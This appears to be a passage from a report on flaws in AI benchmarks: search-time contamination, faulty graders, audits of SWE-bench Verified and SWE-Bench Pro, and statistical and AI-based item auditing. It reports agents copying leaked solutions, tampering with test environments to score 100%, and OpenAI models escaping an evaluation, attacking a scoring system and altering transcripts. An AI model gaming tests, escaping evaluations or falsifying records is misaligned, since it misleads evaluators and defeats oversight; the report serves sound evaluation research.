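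Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026, a month after launching the index. It gives no reason in the version history of its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. After a different benchmark replaced SWE-Bench Pro, Codex's index score rose from 65 to 76, overtaking Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Leakage may not explain the whole change, because the new benchmark has different tasks and OpenAI's audit found many faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

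Artificial Analysis still allows internet access on some tests, but an agent that obtains the reference solution gets zero. On its terminal tasks, an agent may read a library's documentation, and it isn't penalized for searching for the solution if it finds nothing and works out the answer itself.

AI agents that search the web can find the answers to question-and-answer benchmarks online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, recorded the pages that three search agents from the company Perplexity retrieved during Humanity's Last Exam and two other benchmarks. On about 3.4% of the exam's questions, an agent found a copy with the answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. The agents did better on these questions, but the questions might have been easier. So Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions from all three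 benchmarks, and accuracy fell by about 15%. A drop of this size on 3.4% of the questions would lower the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point.

Other websites probably add to this. Scores on the exam also fell when Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before the exam's release, although the date filter could miss pages without a recorded date.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied what benchmark material an agent has to find before it benefits. They ran an Alibaba search agent on six medical benchmarks and separated three cases: search results that point to a benchmark's web pages, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both question and answer. Only the third reliably helped. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found answers to nearly a quarter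 of the questions. Its own answer was right 19% of the time just before it found the benchmark's answer, and 79% of the time one step later.

Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. The evidence for this figure is weak, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add two points at most. The 4% matches the gap between the agent's score on all the questions (24.8%) and its score on those where no benchmark-related page appeared (20.8%), but the two groups may differ in difficulty.

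A high rate of leakage can also have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The model could answer nearly all the questions without searching, whether from medical knowledge or from having seen them in training.

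### Repairing CVE-Bench, and the limits of a checklist

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which several of them helped build. It tests whether agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and uses the delay to infer its contents. The grader passed an agent if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the command had never run. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

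The team also found a shortcut in a task that required agents to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents kept passing the task in trial runs because they could contact the server themselves over the internal network. Closing that route reduced their success rate by 10%. Zhu and colleagues report that the checklist cut the overestimation of performance by 33 percentage points, a result that cybersecurity experts confirmed. Most of that improvement seems to have come from the grader.

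A checklist can miss flaws that the people filling it in don't know about. SWE-bench Verified passed all ten task checks, including the one for isolation from the answers. Yet Jain notes that SWE-bench's environments contained later code history, which its maintainers have since removed. Cybench, a set of security challenges, was the only one of the ten benchmarks to pass every task and grader check, but Hamin and Edelman found runs in which agents had searched the web for its solutions and walkthroughs.

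The Cybench result doesn't mean that the assessment was careless. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that whether a model finds answers during a test depends on the particular run, including which model is used and what it is permitted to do. A benchmark's developers can't guarantee in advance that nobody will run it with open internet access. They also can't rely on trials with today's models, because a trial with Opus 4.6 would have suggested that the leaks in SWE-Bench Pro hardly mattered.

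Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the intended ability. Zhu and colleagues describe a version of CVE-Bench in which one of the agent's possible goals is to put a server out of service. Hamin and Edelman consider it cheating if a model crashes the server with a generic attack without using the specific weakness under test. They found this in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's internal CVE-Bench.

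The main safeguard against leaks is to close the known routes to the solutions and then read the transcripts. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how its evaluators hid the code history and blocked GitHub, and warns that stronger models may find ways around these measures. CAISI adds that spot checks can miss rare cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, Hamin and Edelman found solution contamination in at least 0.1% of runs. At that rate, reading 100 random transcripts gives only about a 10% chance of seeing a case. CAISI therefore recommends AI tools that can search all the transcripts.

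Transcripts may not be enough if an agent breaks out of the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. The independent investigation concluded that the attack targeted the scoring system, and it also found altered transcripts. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to monitor the boundary of the test environment separately.

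## Checking whether the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones

One WebArena task required an agent to list which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommend a single book. The agent correctly listed all five, but the grader compared its answer with a stored text and recorded a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 false fails like this one among 150 failed runs by agents that operate a browser or a desktop.

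The task was sound and the agent had completed it, so only the grader was at fault. Graders also accept incorrect work, but several of the best-known audits hardly checked for this.

### How each kind of grader fails

Text matching is the simplest grading method. An exact match requires the whole response to equal the stored answer, so "The answer is Paris" can fail when the stored answer is "Paris". A partial match only requires the stored answer to appear somewhere in the response, so "not Paris" or a list of every capital in Europe can pass. Some graders also require a format that the instructions don't specify. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that hidden assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3%.

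They also found that WebArena's partial matching ignores extra text in a response. Their introduction attributes a 5.2% overestimate of agents' performance to faults in the text matching, but their detailed findings give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and also blame a model judge, which accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A". Text matching alone may therefore account for less than 5.2%.

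Software tests can be too strict, like the scikit-learn test that required one exact warning, or too weak to catch a bad patch. They can also be unstable. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran the tests for 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks three times on each patch. On two tasks, a patch that should always fail got different verdicts from one run to the next.

Random-input testing, or fuzzing, runs the model's program and a reference program on the same generated inputs and compares the outputs. It works only if the inputs can reveal a mistake. For example, if a function should leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, a program that always returns zero will pass when all the generated inputs are negative.

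KernelBench's grader had a similar gap. It generated new numbers for each test of a graphics-chip program but always arranged them in arrays of the same shape and memory layout, so programs that would fail on other arrays could pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of programs and estimate that this inflated the share graded as correct by 31 percentage points. The programs all came from one AI system, so the figure may differ for others.

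State checks examine what the agent leaves behind, such as a database or a set of files. They produce false fails if a task has several valid end states and the grader accepts only one, and false passes if they examine too little. Zhang and colleagues tested the grading of 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. For each task, they made slightly incorrect versions of the correct sequence of actions by leaving out a step or changing one value. On 33 tasks the grader accepted at least one incorrect version, and on average it rejected only 53% of them. On another 24, doing nothing passed the database check, as in the original τ-bench. The grader never rejected a correct sequence with a harmless extra action added.

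Model judges can handle answers in free text, but they add errors of their own. MCP-Atlas, a 500-task test of tool use, relies on one model to decide whether an answer contains each fact in the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues gave this judge answers whose correctness they already knew:

- When they submitted the reference facts word for word, the judge gave full credit on only 475 tasks.
- It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks.
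- Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%. It failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks, and passed numbers that were 6% off on 40.
- On 72 tasks its verdict changed when they submitted the same input twice, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

The unstable verdicts are especially awkward, because a model's score can change between two gradings of the same answers.

### Correct solutions that fail

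By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, so it selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team re-checked every fault they reported.

A review of 138 tasks found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too strict about how the solution was written. In 26 (18.8%), the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention. The other seven (5.1%) had assorted problems.

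The task pylint-4551 shows how a test can be too strict. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and its pyreverse component draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this created a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the user's issue, and the hidden tests import that function by name. If a model solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

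The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the task description does. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` in the maths library SymPy looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user pointed out that it misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, with *a* = 289 (17 × 17), *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 leave a remainder of 0, so the function should return 0. The task description contains only this complaint, but the developer's pull request also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of *p* that aren't prime. The tests cover all of these changes, and OpenAI often saw models make the requested fix correctly and still fail.

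*Multi-step SWE* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, calls such faults instruction–verifier mismatches. Its builders try to prevent them by basing both the instructions and the tests on a source that exists independently of the benchmark, such as the standard version of the database program SQLite. They give the model this source or a reference to it. A final review confirms that every behaviour the tests check is either in the instructions or follows from the source.

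The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had trouble with, and selecting for difficulty concentrates impossible tasks, just as it concentrates wrong answer keys in exams. The audit shows that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty. The engineers didn't review the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept some solutions, but they may reject other correct ones or be weak enough to accept wrong ones.

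If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% that models had reached. In practice, a model can sometimes pass one by guessing a function name or remembering it from training. OpenAI suspected the latter after probing several models for memorised fixes.

When a grader rejects correct work, benchmark builders can easily blame the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes 28 defects that the builders of a set of software-revival tasks found in their graders. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail. The builders had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

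Dong and colleagues looked for the same mistake in computer-use benchmarks. They sampled 150 published runs from five benchmarks, all recorded as failures. Two AI models labelled every run from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%), the failure wasn't the agent's fault, and another five remained unclear.

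| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failed runs reviewed | False fails | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address and page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records and fields in business software | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text, for questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |

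The broken tasks in AssistantBench involved search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHA pages that blocked the agent. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. The OSWorld grader also rejected some valid solutions, mostly because its designers hadn't foreseen them.

The samples are too small to rank the five benchmarks, and the overall figure has a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%. All four reviewers labelled 104 of the runs, including the hardest cases, and the share that each judged to be wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one AI model found 8 wrongly failed runs instead of 14 and the other found 6 instead of 10, so an auditor who reads only text logs could miss about 40% of them.

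False fails at this rate would matter on a leaderboard. If an agent scores 40% and 10.7% of its failures are false, its score should be about six points higher, assuming all its passes are genuine.

### Wrong solutions that pass

PolyFit is a function in the Python charting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. One SWE-bench task asks for a version that handles missing data. A patch by an IBM agent deleted missing values from the *x* and *y* lists separately, then reported an error if the lists had different lengths. The patch passed the benchmark's test, which used data with values missing from both lists, but it fails when values are missing only from *x*.

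Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, exposed this patch by comparing it with the developer's fix:

1. GPT-4o reads the issue, the code and the existing tests, and writes more tests.
2. The researchers run the new tests on both the developer's fix and a patch that passed the original tests.
3. If the results differ, two of the researchers read the patches and tests and decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

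The last step, human review, is important because the method treats the developer's fix as correct. A new test could otherwise enforce an incidental detail of that fix and become another over-strict test.

The researchers found inadequate tests in 36 tasks across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. On the 26 affected tasks in Verified, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong. OpenAI's 2024 review, which hardly looked for weak tests, had kept all 26 tasks.

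Yu and colleagues also repaired the program that extracts results from the test logs. Among other errors, it misread the names of tests whose log entries ran over two lines. These errors left more than half of the tasks in each subset with incorrect test lists. The repair exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified, nearly all of them different from the 92 found by the other correction. Together, the two corrections found 169 wrong patches in Verified and 176 in Lite, so misread results accounted for almost half of the wrong passes in Verified.

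Corrected scores changed the rank of 11 of 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on Lite. Amazon's agent had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of devlo with 54.2%. Seven of Amazon's patches and three of devlo's were wrong, which left both at 53.6%. Most of the leading agents lost only one or two points, but their scores were close enough for that to change their ranks. These corrections are a minimum, since the method works only on tasks that some agent has already passed and can catch only the mistakes that GPT-4o's tests trigger. Passing the stronger tests also doesn't guarantee that a project's maintainers would merge the patch.

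Zhang and colleagues found much cruder false passes in Agents' Last Exam, where each task has its own grading program. In one task, an agent has to match transactions to customers. The grader compares only five totals, so it gives full marks even if every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Another grader passes a medical-style survival analysis in which random numbers have replaced the survival times. Of the 82 graders they examined, 27 accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one.

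Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line tasks) without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted the output as genuine.

### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI maintains. OpenAI published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in July, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This time the reviewers looked for both right answers that the grader rejected and wrong answers that it accepted.

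An automated filter first read the instructions, models' attempts and tests for all 731 tasks, and flagged 286. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. The result was 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

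The reviewers found four main types of fault:

- **Over-strict tests** enforce details of the solution that the prompt doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

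Low coverage is the fault that lets wrong answers pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, it was the label engineers chose most often, but the agent-assisted review found it in only 4.1%. That review may have been worse at detecting missing tests than unfair ones.

Models can pass some of the tasks counted as broken. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes probably came from weak tests, and others from lucky guesses or leaked fixes. An honest model could therefore score above 70%.

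OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for benchmarks that experienced developers create specifically for testing models. Scale AI doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

Datacurve, a startup with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, had already criticised SWE-Bench Pro in May. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 tasks at random and collected three attempts at each from ten model configurations. A language model judged whether each attempt solved the task. Judged this way, the official tests had accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

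VentureBeat also gives an overall error rate of 32%. The 8.5% and the 24% must therefore both be shares of all attempts, because otherwise the overall rate would lie between them. This means that more than 24% of correct solutions failed.

Unlike OpenAI, Datacurve sampled tasks at random, so its result is an estimate for the whole benchmark. But 30 tasks is a small sample, the judge was a model, and Datacurve benefits if people lose confidence in SWE-Bench Pro. Still, VentureBeat describes one clear grading error, in which an agent failed because the tests tried to import a private function from the original developer's solution and the agent had put the same logic elsewhere.

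On DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, the same method found only 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false fails. Zhang and colleagues also consider its graders the strongest they examined. Yet when they removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions, 36 of 106 tasks had at least one incomplete version that still received full marks. Both results can be right, because the models seldom made the errors that the tests miss. A future model that writes different code, or learns to do only what the tests check, could have a much higher rate of false passes.

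### Sampling passes as well as failures

A false pass is recorded as a success, so a sample of failures can't contain any. Let *S* be the recorded score, *u* the share of recorded passes that are wrong, and *v* the share of recorded failures that are actually correct. Then

corrected score = *S*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *S*)*v*

An auditor who reads only failures learns *v* but not *u*, and every correction raises the score. Suppose a model has a recorded score of 60%, and 15% of its passes and 15% of its failures were graded wrongly. Correcting only the failures raises the score to 66%, but correcting the passes too would lower it to 57%, so the audit has moved the score in the wrong direction. Reading only failures may also lead to bad repairs, because loosening a test to accept more correct solutions can also make it accept more wrong ones.

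Audits disagree about which error is more common, possibly because they choose their samples differently. The builders of the software-revival tasks investigated disagreements between models and graders, and found 24 defects that made graders fail correct work and two that made them pass incorrect work. Zhang and colleagues set out to write wrong solutions as well as correct ones. Of the 158 suspected faults in Agents' Last Exam that remained after their review, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't estimate false passes.

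An audit that covers both errors could go like this:

1. **Test the grader on known solutions.** The reference solution should pass and an empty one should fail. Near-misses should fail, and correct solutions in a different form should pass.
2. **Check surprising verdicts by hand.** A change to a correct solution doesn't always break it. On Terminal-Bench, the tests accepted 44 of 133 results that Zhang and colleagues had altered, but 34 of the 44 still met every requirement.
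3. **Collect real attempts** from both strong and weak models, and separate the recorded passes from the recorded failures.
4. **Draw a random sample from each group,** spread over many tasks. Attempts at the same task share the same tests, so ten of them tell the auditor less than one attempt at each of ten tasks.
5. **Hide the verdict from the reviewers,** as with answer keys, and give them the full record of the attempt, including any screenshots.
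6. **Report both error rates,** with the number of attempts behind each. Count broken tasks and unclear cases separately.

A single agreement figure can hide a difference between how often a grader accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that a grader was right on 99.25% of 1,200 outputs with known labels. It accepted three of 800 invalid outputs (0.38%) and rejected six of 400 valid ones (1.5%), so it was four times as likely to be wrong about a valid output. When people judged 200 of the cases without seeing the labels, both error rates came to 2.0%. With only 200 cases, the difference from the larger test could be chance.

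Ruling out rare errors takes a large sample. If reviewers find no false passes among *n* randomly chosen passes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Thirty correct passes are compatible with a false-pass rate of 10%, and it takes about 300 to lower the limit to 1%. By the same calculation, finding no false fails among the 24 WorkArena runs is compatible with a false-fail rate of about 12%.

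Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results and a list of the hidden requirements that its tests assume. For the pylint task, that list would have shown that the tests need a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention.

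## Finding suspect items with response statistics and AI auditors

An expert who spent ten minutes on each of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would need more than 2,300 hours, over a year of full-time work, and nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects. Most of that time would be spent on sound questions, because Gema and colleagues estimated that only about one question in 15 is faulty. The Stanford AI Lab notes that grading faults take even longer to find, since the reviewer has to read models' responses as well as the question and its answer key.

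Auditors therefore need a quick way to choose which items to read first. They can look for odd patterns in existing model results, or have AI models read the items before people do.

### An odd pattern in the results

A response matrix has a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 where the model got the item right and a 0 where it got it wrong. On a sound item, models that do well on the whole benchmark should usually beat models that do badly. If the stronger models do worse, the item's answer key may be wrong.

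The *item-total correlation* measures this. It is the ordinary correlation between the models' results on one item and their total scores, and it runs from −1 to 1. Here are six invented models, A to F, and two items:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 90 | 85 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Item 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the three weakest models match the key on item 1. The average total score is 67.5, and the average result on item 1 is 0.5. For each model, multiply its distance from one average by its distance from the other. The six products add up to −52.5, and the correlation is

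r = −52.5 / √(1.5 × 2,087.5) ≈ −0.94

where 1.5 and 2,087.5 are the sums of the squared distances for item 1 and for the total scores. If the key turns out to be wrong and A, B and C all gave the right answer, correcting it changes the correlation to +0.94.

Item 2 is merely hard. Only the best model gets it right, and the item's correlation is +0.54. Counting failures alone would make item 2 look more suspicious than item 1, because five models miss it, compared with three for item 1.

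### Why a sound item should not correlate negatively

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of reporting a model's result as one average score. If that average contains everything the results can tell us about the model's ability, then a single ability θ must lie behind all the items. The chance that a model gets an item right is then

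P = σ(θ − z)

Here z is the item's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Statisticians call this the Rasch model.

For any two items and any two models, the abler model has the better chance of answering each item correctly. The gap between the models' chances therefore has the same sign on both items, so the product of the two gaps can't be negative. Averaged over all pairs of models, this product is twice the covariance between the items, as long as luck on one item doesn't affect luck on the other. So any two items should have a correlation of zero or more, and each item should correlate positively with the total. The argument works for any curve that rises with ability, not just the Rasch curve.

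Truong and colleagues compute three statistics for each item and treat low or negative values as a warning:

- The average *tetrachoric correlation* between the item and all the others. This assumes that each right-or-wrong result comes from a cut-off on a hidden continuous scale, and estimates how strongly two such scales correlate.
- The *scalability coefficient*, which adds up the item's covariances with the other items and compares the sum with chance variation.
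- The item-total correlation.

They tried the three statistics on 997 GSM8K problems, 88 of which Vendrow and colleagues had already identified as faulty. All three found the faulty problems faster than two simpler measures of disagreement between models. But each missed some, and they flagged partly different problems, so it helps to use more than one.

They then used the tetrachoric correlation to pick 50 suspect items from each of nine benchmarks, which cover school maths, medicine, general knowledge, Thai exams and AI safety. Reviewers with suitable backgrounds, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, checked the items. The method was most precise on one benchmark, where 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a real flaw. On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty problems that the earlier review had missed.

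Some of the flaws would be hard to spot by reading the item alone. One task in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench asks for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher, presumably because their stories contained no ethnic stereotype. In ThaiExam, a question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but text-recognition software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, so none of the options was correct.

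Response statistics test an item together with the grader that marked it. A GSM8K problem about popsicles gives prices in the form $0.25, but the grader from HELM, the public leaderboard that supplied the response matrices, accepted $7 as the answer and rejected $7.00. Another grader might accept both forms, and the correlation would then not flag the problem.

### Valid items that test a different skill

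Suppose that nearly all the items in a benchmark test maths and one tests knowledge of poetry. The poetry item's correlation with the total score depends on how the two skills are correlated across the models tested. It will probably be positive among general-purpose models, which tend to improve at everything at once. But it can become negative if the auditor adds several models that are excellent at maths and poor at poetry, even though the poetry item has a correct key and clear wording.

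Truong and colleagues analyze items that need a mixture of skills. To a first approximation, correlations between these items stay positive if the skills correlate positively across models and having more of a skill never hurts performance. Either condition can fail, and Land and Bikel found a mild example in reward models, which developers train to score other models' responses. These models scored above their own average on tests of which response people prefer and below it on factual multiple-choice questions.

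Removing the poetry item makes sense if the benchmark is meant to measure only maths. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) counts items that test an unintended skill as bad, along with those that have wrong keys, bad grading or ambiguity. But if the benchmark is meant to cover general knowledge, deleting every item with a negative correlation would gradually remove the less common subjects. You can't tell from a response matrix which case applies. Hardy and colleagues' statistic needs fewer assumptions about the shape of the relationship between items, but they intend it only as a way to order items for review.

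The choice of models also affects how well the method finds real faults. A school exam may have thousands of test takers, while a benchmark often has results from fewer than 100 models, many trained on similar data. On GSM8K, precision rose as Truong and colleagues included more models and models from more developers. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and adding new models every quarter.

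### Comparing a rising curve with a falling one

Land and Bikel look for wrong keys with a more detailed model from *item response theory*, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams. The probability that a model's answer matches the key is

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends.
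- a is the item's discrimination, which determines how steep the curve is.
- c is the floor, the chance that a very weak model matches the key. With four options and random guessing it would be 0.25.
- d is the ceiling, the chance that an extremely strong model matches the key.

On a sound item, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, the strongest models will almost never match it, so d should be close to 0. For example, with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.25 and d = 1, a weak model (θ = −3) matches the key 29% of the time and a strong one (θ = 3) 96% of the time. If d = 0 instead, the weak model matches it 24% of the time and the strong one 1%.

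It might seem natural to estimate d for each item and sort by the result. But 12,357 of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted had a ceiling above 0.999, so d barely separated them. The fitting program also sometimes settled on a poor solution, such as a ceiling of 0.73 for an item whose key was wrong. They therefore fit each item twice:

1. They estimate every model's ability from the 16,300 items on which results broadly follow the overall ranking, and keep those abilities fixed.
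2. They find the best curve for the item with d = 1, and then the best curve with d = 0.
3. They compare the two curves by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a curve assigns to the results that actually occurred, averaged over the models.

The suspicion score is the log-likelihood with d = 0 minus the log-likelihood with d = 1. On item 1 from the invented example, a falling curve can fit the six results almost perfectly, for a log-likelihood near 0. A rising curve fits best when it is flat at 50%, which gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is therefore about 0.69, and any positive score is a warning.

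Land and Bikel applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They left out most near-duplicate models, and items on which every generative model agreed. Of the 200 items with the highest scores, 95% had a wrong label. The much simpler method of sorting items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key came close, at 91.5%. The advantage disappears with fewer models. Precision in the top 100 fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. With seven models, counting disagreements did slightly better.

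### Who decided that the labels were wrong?

Land and Bikel could not re-check 20,000 items by hand, so they had GPT-5.4 decide which labels were wrong. For each item, it read the arguments of up to three strong models that agreed with the key and up to three that preferred the main alternative. The 95% precision therefore measures how often GPT-5.4, itself a strong model, rejected the key on items where strong models tended to reject it. If these models share a misconception, the detector flags a correct key and GPT-5.4 wrongly confirms the flag.

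Land and Bikel partly address this. When they removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and repeated the analysis, the ranking hardly changed, so the detector doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's own answers. They also read every item outside GPQA Diamond that scored above 0.05 and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors, though it sometimes called a label correct when both responses were acceptable. But removing one model can't remove a bias the others share, and a person who reads the items after seeing the models' arguments isn't fully independent.

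The 95% also leaves out items that GPT-5.4 classed as subjective. If those count as faulty too, 81% of all 874 flagged items had a problem, compared with 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged ones. By GPT-5.4's labels, the method therefore caught about 700 faulty items and missed about 550.

GPQA Diamond provides a partial check on false alarms, since experts wrote and validated its questions. Land and Bikel treated all its keys as correct and found that six of 165 questions had positive scores. On these six, weak models guessed almost at random while strong models agreed on one attractive wrong answer, as the question writers had intended. A wrong key would produce the same pattern. Some of the six keys may be wrong, but the response matrix can't distinguish the two cases.

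Correlations and curves also can't identify flawed items when every model gets the same result. Land and Bikel read the 27 items that every generative model had missed, and judged 22 labels wrong and five subjective. One item asks how to make escargot, and the response labeled better is a one-sentence summary, while the one labeled worse is a full recipe. Most of the 27 items offered only two responses, so this result may not apply to tests with open answers. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026), which checks benchmarks for circuit-design code, also starts with tasks that all models fail and has people confirm which are flawed.

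### Auto Benchmark Audit

Response statistics require results from many models and can't identify what is wrong with an item. An AI auditor can read an item and propose a diagnosis without those results.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit, which works as follows:

1. The user supplies the benchmark's name and web address.
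2. An AI agent downloads the benchmark. It writes and runs a script that puts every task into one format, with the instructions, the reference answer and the location of the tests and other files.
3. A second agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, opens the files for a single task. It compares what the instructions ask for with what the grader requires.
4. For each problem, this agent states whether the fault is in the instructions, the environment or the evaluation. It also cites the file that shows the fault and suggests a repair.
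5. It rates the severity from 0 to 2 by imagining five experienced developers who can see only the instructions. A clear task gets 0, however difficult it is. A gap that developers could close with some research gets 1. A "major" issue, rated 2, is one that no amount of expertise can overcome, or a test that checks the wrong thing.

In static mode, the auditor reads only the task and its files. In trajectory mode, it also reads the records of agents that attempted the task. An audit costs roughly $0.60 per task, or about $300 for a 500-task benchmark.

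Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged major issues in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Major issue | Minor issue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
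| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval and search | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Maths | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

The benchmarks came from recent model announcements and the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Wang and colleagues sampled only part of the larger ones, often 200 tasks. The 25.7% figure therefore describes this collection and isn't an estimate for all AI benchmarks.

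The rates also vary widely within a field. Four of the 22 safety benchmarks account for more than half of the safety tasks with major issues. One of the four, BenchmarkCards, is a collection of documentation about other benchmarks. The auditor reported major issues in 197 of its 200 sampled entries, probably because the rubric was designed for test tasks and doesn't suit documentation. In OS-Harm, which tests whether computer-use agents cause harm, the auditor found major issues in only eight of 110 tasks. The 42.2% is therefore a poor guide to any particular safety benchmark.

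### How far the 25.7% can be trusted

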